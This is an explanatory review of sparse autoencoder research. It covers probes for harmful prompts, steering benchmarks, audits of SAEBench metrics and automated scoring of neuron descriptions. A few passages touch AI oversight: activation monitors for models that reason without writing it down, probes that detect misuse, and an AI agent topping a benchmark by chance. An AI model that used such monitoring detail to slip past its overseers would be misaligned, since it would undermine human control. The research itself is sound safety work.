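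The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes on a single SAE latent generally did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment suggests that the SAEs had lost relevant information. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar prompts, it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. Testing only on familiar prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss.

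Wang and colleagues' linear probes missed most harmful prompts from new datasets, but the training data here, like those for Google's Gemini probes, were probably harder to separate by wording alone. Smith and colleagues included harmless prompts with alarming content and removed formatting differences between their two datasets. They used an SAE to find some of those differences. One of the latents that best separated the datasets responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the HarmBench requests were all instructions. The SAE therefore helped improve the linear probe, which outperformed the SAE probes. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes had almost no room to do better, but they also failed to match it.

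The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority for now. They said this experiment alone would not have been enough to justify that, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, unlearning and steering, and the few clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, but suspected that the field had overinvested in them. They advised people continuing this work to spend much less time improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time studying why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

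### 113 datasets and five simple methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, since a single task might happen to suit linear probes. The tasks included predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

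They tested whether adding SAE probes to the five simple methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, first with the five baselines alone and then with SAE probes added. This procedure guards against the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will often beat a single baseline by luck. That mistake is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

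With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in these easy conditions, so they also tested four harder ones.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Five baselines, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
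| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Five baselines, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |
| Changed text | Language or names, in eight datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

SAE probes won on some datasets. In the harder conditions, the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets, so a paper on only a few well-chosen tasks could have reported a clear success.

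Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods matched some apparent advantages of SAEs, such as finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues describe a single latent that judged whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known dataset, because many of those labels were wrong. An SAE can also reveal accidental cues, as the question-mark latent did, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find such cues by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

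The other apparent advantage of SAEs was in detecting information spread across a long prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAEs slightly improved detection of biology-related misuse when probes used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt. Such probes sometimes beat a linear probe that uses only the last token, but they also have more of the prompt to work with, so the comparison is weak evidence that SAEs help. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the linear probe with an attention probe, SAEs no longer had a consistent advantage.

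### Steering and detection on AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares methods for steering and detection on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to work a given concept into the answer. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

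score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't raise its score by forcing the concept in so strongly that the model's output stops making sense.

Prompting averaged about 0.89, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, averaged about 0.62. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.24, and SAEs scored about 0.17. For detecting the concept, the difference in averages had an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAEs.

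Prompting is in one sense an unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball, but it makes the result less informative about what SAEs have learned. The difference in averages is a fairer comparison because it also adds a direction to the activations. But it needs labeled examples, whereas the standard SAE method in AxBench relied on automatic descriptions of the latents.

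### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of the latents. They replaced those descriptions with topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including sports, cooking and law.

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on a forum's posts and record which latents fire.
2. For each latent, compute the share of a post's tokens on which it fires. If the share exceeds a threshold, count this as a prediction that the post has a certain tag.
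3. Score every pair of latent and tag by how well the predictions match the real tags, with an adjustment for how common each tag is.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and latents with a low "output score", an estimate of how well a latent can steer.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered the model with each latent, using cross-validation to choose the best of 20 strengths for that latent. On several forums, the overall score was about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA and far above its figure for SAEs, but prompting was still better. On the concept rating alone, SAEs scored nearly as high as prompting, so the latents mostly introduced the right topic. The remaining gap must therefore be mainly in fluency and instruction following, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage".

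Several choices help explain why Jørgensen and Hansen's results differ so much from AxBench's, and the most important is how the concepts are chosen. AxBench tests every method on a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags. If no latent matches "baseball" well, they leave baseball out. Their results show that an SAE has some latents that steer well, while AxBench measures how well each method steers when someone needs a particular concept.

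The tags also seem to be easier than AxBench's concepts, because prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own tags, where it might also have improved, so we can't conclude that SAEs equal LoRA on the same task. The same problem applies to the difference in averages. It would be the natural baseline here, because their method needs labeled posts, and anyone who has those can compute one without an SAE.

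Steering strength probably explains less than they suggest. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but AxBench reports choosing a strength for each concept.

Their best evidence comes from a comparison that avoids most of these problems. They restored the original automatic descriptions of the latents their procedure selected, then compared these latents with randomly chosen ones. The selected latents steered better, even without the filter on output scores. So some latents are much better for steering than others, and an average over many latents underestimates what a careful user can achieve. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on another layer and the four remaining forums.

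### Whether the negative results concern SAEs or interpretability

In the comments on DeepMind's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the team had drawn the wrong lesson. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he said, a probe limited to a few of its latents might do no better on new data than an ordinary probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, no interpretability method would have helped in this way, and Marks saw little reason to expect that one would.

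Smith and colleagues had conceded part of this in the post, writing that harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and that they were no longer sure whether even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe. Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept of harm, slightly different from the datasets', and that an SAE that found the model's version would do worse on a test based on the datasets' labels. A better test might be to predict something the model will do, such as refuse a request.

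A member of the DeepMind team replied that if people work on SAEs for their practical value, SAEs should help with a task as important as this one. The team member also thought such a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The experiment on reconstructions supports that view. The probe trained on reconstructions could use everything the SAE had kept, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain its loss of 0.048 on new prompts. Marks's argument is persuasive about the sparse probes, but this loss is a defect of the SAEs themselves, and Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs in particular.

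Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people read what the latents represent and discard those that seem irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets with changed text, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. On two, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. Three datasets are too few to settle the matter, but the gains are in the direction Marks would predict.

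Marks's main example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. No labeled examples in the training data separate gender from profession, so a standard probe can't learn to ignore gender. A person who can read the latents could find the ones about gender and switch them off. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thinks interpretability is one of very few approaches that could work when such examples are missing. Another commenter doubted that they would often be missing in practice, since people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

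### The case for discovery

Probes and prompts can't replace an SAE when nobody knows what to look for, and many defenders of SAEs now emphasize this use. A latent that tracks its concept poorly can still help, because it only has to suggest an idea that the researcher then checks by other means. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem with question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

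But there are simple baselines for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used linear probes to find similar faults, as described above. Marks mentions an "auditing game", in which teams try to find out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately altered. According to Marks, semantic search, which looks for training documents by meaning, turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs there. One reply to Marks compares SAEs to clustering algorithms and questions whether they produce better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's activations and no expensive training beforehand.

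Discovery is also harder to measure than detection or steering. Researchers have no list of unknown concepts to check an SAE's findings against, and a researcher who learns something from an SAE usually can't tell how long it would have taken without one. Auditing games help because the organizers know the answer, so they can compare teams that have different tools. Until there are more comparisons like that, the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery is plausible but has little evidence.

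An even simpler alternative is to study the model's own neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in large models without training an SAE. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers would have to show that SAEs reveal something the neurons do not.

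### Where the laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's team changed course further in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on problems that matter for AI safety. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and recommended tasks that researchers can test empirically on today's models. These tasks are still proxies for the eventual goal, but success at them is easier to verify than whether an SAE has found a model's true features.

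According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as "a valuable tool" and presents a new variant. The company has also developed other ways to read a model's activations. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own internal states into ordinary text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders.

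*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a broader change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, the goal that first made SAEs attractive. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. The team also investigates real cases of misbehavior, where it matters what the model was representing when it acted.

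## The reliability of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Comparisons with probes and prompts help people decide whether to use SAEs at all. People who design SAEs usually use a benchmark to judge which of two designs is better. The standard one is *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures. It was built because most work on new designs reported little beyond reconstruction at a given sparsity, and a design can do well on that while its latents get worse.

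Feature absorption is one way a sparse autoencoder can score better on sparsity while its latents become harder to interpret. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with S and another fires on the word "short". The first is redundant whenever "short" appears, so training can build "starts with S" into the "short" latent and make the first latent stop firing on that word. L0, the number of active latents, falls and reconstruction doesn't suffer, but the latent for S now has an exception that its description doesn't reveal.

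### What SAEBench measures

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse. It trains each classifier on only the *k* latents whose average values differ most between the two classes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates an experiment like Marks's with professions and gender.

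1. Train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it can rely on gender, profession or both.
2. Find the *N* latents that matter most to a separate probe for gender, and set them to zero.
3. Test the classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

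If deletion raises accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and an unbiased classifier reaches 90, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate probe for each of several professions. It deletes the *N* latents most relevant to one profession and compares the damage:

score = drop in accuracy for that profession − average drop for the others

The score is high if each profession has its own latents.

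The software computes the explanation score by testing the descriptions of 1,000 latents on 14 passages each. Ten of the passages are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71 percent of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL as their causal editing test. The software learns which latent values to copy from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Half of the score, "cause", measures whether the intended fact changes, and the other half, "isolation", measures whether the other facts stay the same. The three remaining measures cover loss recovered, absorption and unlearning.

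### Gains on reconstruction that did not carry over

*SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data. Five of the designs were meant mainly to improve reconstruction. When L0 was below 100, these five differed clearly on reconstruction but were often hard to tell apart on the other measures. The Gated design did better than P-anneal on loss recovered but worse on absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than several other designs but were best or nearly best on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and explanation scores, while absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

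The new measures also had problems. In December 2024, the team reported that older SAEs with a plain ReLU encoder had less absorption than newer ones. After the team improved the training procedure, *SAEBench* reported that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The team believes that many latents in the first batch never fired, a defect that made absorption look low.

### Repeatable, discriminating and valid metrics

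A metric is repeatable if the same SAE gets nearly the same score every time. It is discriminating if the scores of different SAEs differ by much more than the noise. It is valid if SAEs with higher scores are better at what the metric is meant to measure.

The number of latents in an SAE is a perfectly repeatable metric, but it can't distinguish two SAEs of the same width. A checksum of the SAE's weights is repeatable and differs for nearly any two SAEs, but it doesn't measure quality. A valid metric can also fail to distinguish SAEs, just as an exam fails to distinguish students when they all get full marks.

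Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the relation between noise and discrimination on ordinary language model benchmarks. They took small models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different collections of text, and checked how often the small models' ranking predicted the ranking of models with a billion parameters. They defined

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

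noise = standard deviation over the last training checkpoints / average score

The ratio of the spread in models' scores to the noise predicted how often the small models gave the right ranking, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither quantity did so alone. Even a benchmark with very little noise doesn't help rank models that all score about the same on it.

### Noise on a single SAE

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited its measures in 2026. In the first test, Chanin ran each measure five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs is noise. The table includes sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

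| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Noise, % of average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
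| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, each measured once, that is significant at the 5 percent level. The standard deviation of this difference is √2 times *s*, the standard deviation of one score. Because *s* is estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × *s*, or about 3.93*s*.

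Expressing noise as a percentage of the average score exaggerates some differences between metrics. TPP with 50 latents and SCR with 500 have almost the same standard deviation, and TPP looks worse mainly because its average score is so low. But two SAEs would still have to differ on TPP with 50 latents by nearly the full average score for a single comparison to be meaningful. At TPP's standard setting of 10 latents, noise is 39 percent of the average.

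RAVEL's overall score is the average of its cause and isolation scores. Those two scores each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, compared with 0.001 for their average, so when one rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. A researcher who reported only the cause score, which measures how often edits succeed, would be using a much noisier measure.

### Scores that fall as training continues

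In the second test, Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and measured them throughout. Most measures rose with training, but TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger decline was about 0.09 over the run, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference in the table.

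Chanin argues that such a metric implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes don't quite establish that, since they leave out the first 100 million tokens. Longer training might also actually make latents worse in the way SCR measures, for example by spreading information about gender over more of them. *SAEBench* suggests a similar explanation for why larger SAEs often scored worse.

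### Comparison with known features

Chanin's third test makes that defense hard to maintain. It used SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and compared each measure with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the features they had room to learn. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of latents, but it was poor at distinguishing between high-scoring SAEs. With 16 latents, accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

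TPP scores with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03 with SAE quality. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents, but with 500 it was −0.64, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR with 10 latents.

*SAEBench* had warned that comparisons break down at 500 latents, which is more than a person could study, but the perfect SAE lost at a setting the paper describes as reasonable. *SAEBench* had also found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real one. It cautioned that TPP isn't meant for comparisons between models, because probes on a random model start from lower accuracy.

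Chanin advises researchers to avoid both measures. This weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on five measures including these two. Their scores on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still support using them, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on artificial data.

### Close variants

Chanin's four close variants were Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many inner groups of latents had to reconstruct the input at each training step. Chanin measured all 12 training runs, three for each variant, at nine points after a warm-up. For each measure, the audit then calculated

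variant share = variance between variants / (variance between variants + variance between seeds + variance between checkpoints)

In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of 34 scores passed that threshold, counting each setting of a measure separately. Four were basic statistics of the SAE: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL average.

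Even seven is too high a count, because the first three are nearly the same measurement and RAVEL may not belong. The simulation treated every checkpoint as independent, but checkpoints from one run share a seed, and the seed affected RAVEL scores about as much as the variant did (0.26 against 0.25). In a rough calculation that counts each of the 12 training runs as one observation, the differences between variants are still statistically significant on sae-probes but not on RAVEL.

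Chanin also checked whether different measures ranked the SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the close variants. Even the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated, at −0.4. One possible reason is that the four variants are about equally good, although a single run of the benchmark would still rank one of them first.

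Adam Karvonen, one of the lead developers of *SAEBench*, commented under its announcement that improving SAEs could be a good early target for automated AI research, since a training run often costs around a dollar. At that price, an AI agent could try hundreds of close variants, and the best one might score highest mostly by luck.

### Why reconstruction error is so steady

Squared error ranked the close variants in the same order for all three seeds. Across the four very different SAEs, the spread in squared error was 14 times the noise, compared with about 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and less than twice for the explanation score.

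Squared error is this steady because researchers compute it directly from many activations, without labels, extra probes, sampled latents or a language model as judge, and because training minimizes it. Its steadiness makes it attractive to anyone who needs a clear result from one run, but none of these properties shows whether the latents match the model's features.

Among the close variants, the one with a single inner group had the lowest squared error for every seed, probably because each extra group adds a constraint on the same latents and leaves less freedom to reduce the final error. The variant with two groups scored best for every seed on sae-probes with five latents. Both measures were repeatable and distinguished the variants, but they ranked different variants first, and running more seeds would not settle which measure is right.

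### The best measure and its blind spot

Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable measure in the audit. He credits its use of 113 datasets instead of five, and of cross-validation to set the strength of each probe's regularization (the penalty on its weights). The larger number of tasks probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because going from 35 tasks to 113 should cut independent noise by less than half, and with one latent the noise fell about ninefold.

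An SAE can score well on this measure even when its directions are wrong. In a further experiment, Chanin shuffled a working SAE's directions, so that each latent fired at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. A third SAE had random weights and the same L0. SCR and TPP used 10 latents.

| Measure | Working SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
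| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three measures depend only on when latents fire, so they can't detect the damage. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random directions did almost as well as trained ones on sparse probing but much worse on causal editing. The flaw hardly matters when latents are used to detect concepts, but steering a model depends on the directions. SCR and TPP did detect the shuffling, so they can identify a broken SAE even though they are poor at ranking working ones.

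Chanin could not check the explanation score or RAVEL against known features, because artificial activations have no text to describe and no language model to edit. Both metrics are repeatable, but their validity is an open question, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored close to trained ones on both. The evidence for sae-probes is also indirect, because the tests of sparse probing on artificial data used 92 invented tasks rather than the 113 real datasets. The training experiments all used Gemma-2-2b, and the close variants may not have finished improving because they were trained on only 300 million tokens.

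## Automated scores for explanations of neurons and latents

Chanin found that the explanation score barely changes when researchers recompute it on the same SAE. But a repeatable score can still be high for a wrong description or for a latent that reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

### Simulation

Researchers first used explanation scores on single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues studied all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019.

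1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, and ask for a short description of what it responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and a set of excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the real ones *a* over all tokens:

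score = Σ(*a* − average *a*)(*p* − average *p*) / √(Σ(*a* − average *a*)² × Σ(*p* − average *p*)²)

Suppose a neuron fires only on the last word of "please do not stop", with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5, the score is 0.58. If it predicts 0, 0, 0 and 5, the score is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts may not show them firing. The usual test set therefore had ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that neurons in layer 10 still had an average score of only 0.147. The notes also describe a stricter test, in which Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how much its output changed.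 That test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes too much compute for SAEs with millions of latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, asked yes-or-no questions instead. They argued that a latent is zero on nearly all text, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly.

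In detection, a language model acting as judge reads the description and several excerpts, and decides which excerpts make the latent fire. In fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. A common score for both is

balanced accuracy = (share of "yes" items judged correctly + share of "no" items judged correctly) / 2

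Guessing gives 0.5.

The judge's instructions include a worked example of each task, using a latent described as "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection example, the correct answer is yes for an excerpt that mentions the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the fuzzing example, the answer is yes for the Gronkowski excerpt with "tight end" marked. It is no for an excerpt about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, because those words don't match the description, even though the excerpt is about football.

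On an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, fuzzing cost about $680 per 100,000 latents, and the cheapest form of simulation cost $3,600.

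The scores for a single description sometimes differ sharply. One latent's description, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell marked links from marked ordinary text, but couldn't predict which part of a link would make the latent fire. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

### From a high score to an understood model

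Researchers use these scores to argue that they understand part of a model. If a description predicts a latent's firing on the test excerpts, they conclude that it correctly describes when the latent fires in general. They often also conclude that the latent represents something the model learned, and that an SAE with a high average score has broken the model into meaningful parts.

This argument can fail in three ways. A wrong description can score well if the test excerpts don't include the cases that would expose it. A correct description can be about something trivial, such as the presence of one particular word. And the way the software builds the test items may reveal the answers, so that a judge could score well without using the description.

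### Wrong descriptions that score well

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing things that fit each description and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words that made the neuron fire and checked whether those words fit the description.

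The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the examples that fit their descriptions (precision), and only 50 percent of the examples that made them fire fit the descriptions (recall). One neuron described as firing on days of the week fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. The harmonic mean of precision and recall (F1) was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained real information but were much less accurate than their scores suggested.

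They explained the high scores with a simple example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test set. The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000". If a fraction *q* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

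1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.95 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues' test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the strongest activations. When OpenAI announced *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, it said only that a score of 0.8 meant a description accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the low recall may therefore come from weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover.

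Paulo and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model that writes the descriptions examples from the whole range of activations. For one latent, the description based on the strongest examples was about buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting description scored 0.95. But for another latent, a wider range of examples made the description so vague that its score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

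Better sampling of the cases where a latent fires doesn't help identify descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The overly broad description "the word stop" still scores well because random excerpts rarely contain "stop" in any other context. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest harder test cases, using excerpts that make similar latents fire.

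Vague wording makes errors harder to identify. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. The football example in Paulo and colleagues' instructions has the same problem. Its answer key accepts an excerpt about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. It should accept both if the description covers all football positions, and reject both if it covers only tight ends.

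### Descriptions and the model's behavior

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses for the concept described. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose firing closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects.

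This result partly reflects the limits of single neurons, rather than flaws in their descriptions. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's answer, so even a perfect description of one neuron might not help predict the model's behavior.

A low score can also mislead, because some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but fires on inputs with no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. For such latents, they propose scoring a description by how much easier it is to guess after reading text that the model wrote with the latent turned up. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than latents with high ones.

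### Sanity checks for the scoring formulas

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked whether common scoring formulas can distinguish a correct description from one that is too broad or too narrow. Their example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the three pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
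|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and make the neuron fire by the number that do either. Only this measure picks out "pet" as the best description.

The two tests apply the same idea to real neurons. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept and removes half of its labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the percentage of the time that the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over vision and language models.

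| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |

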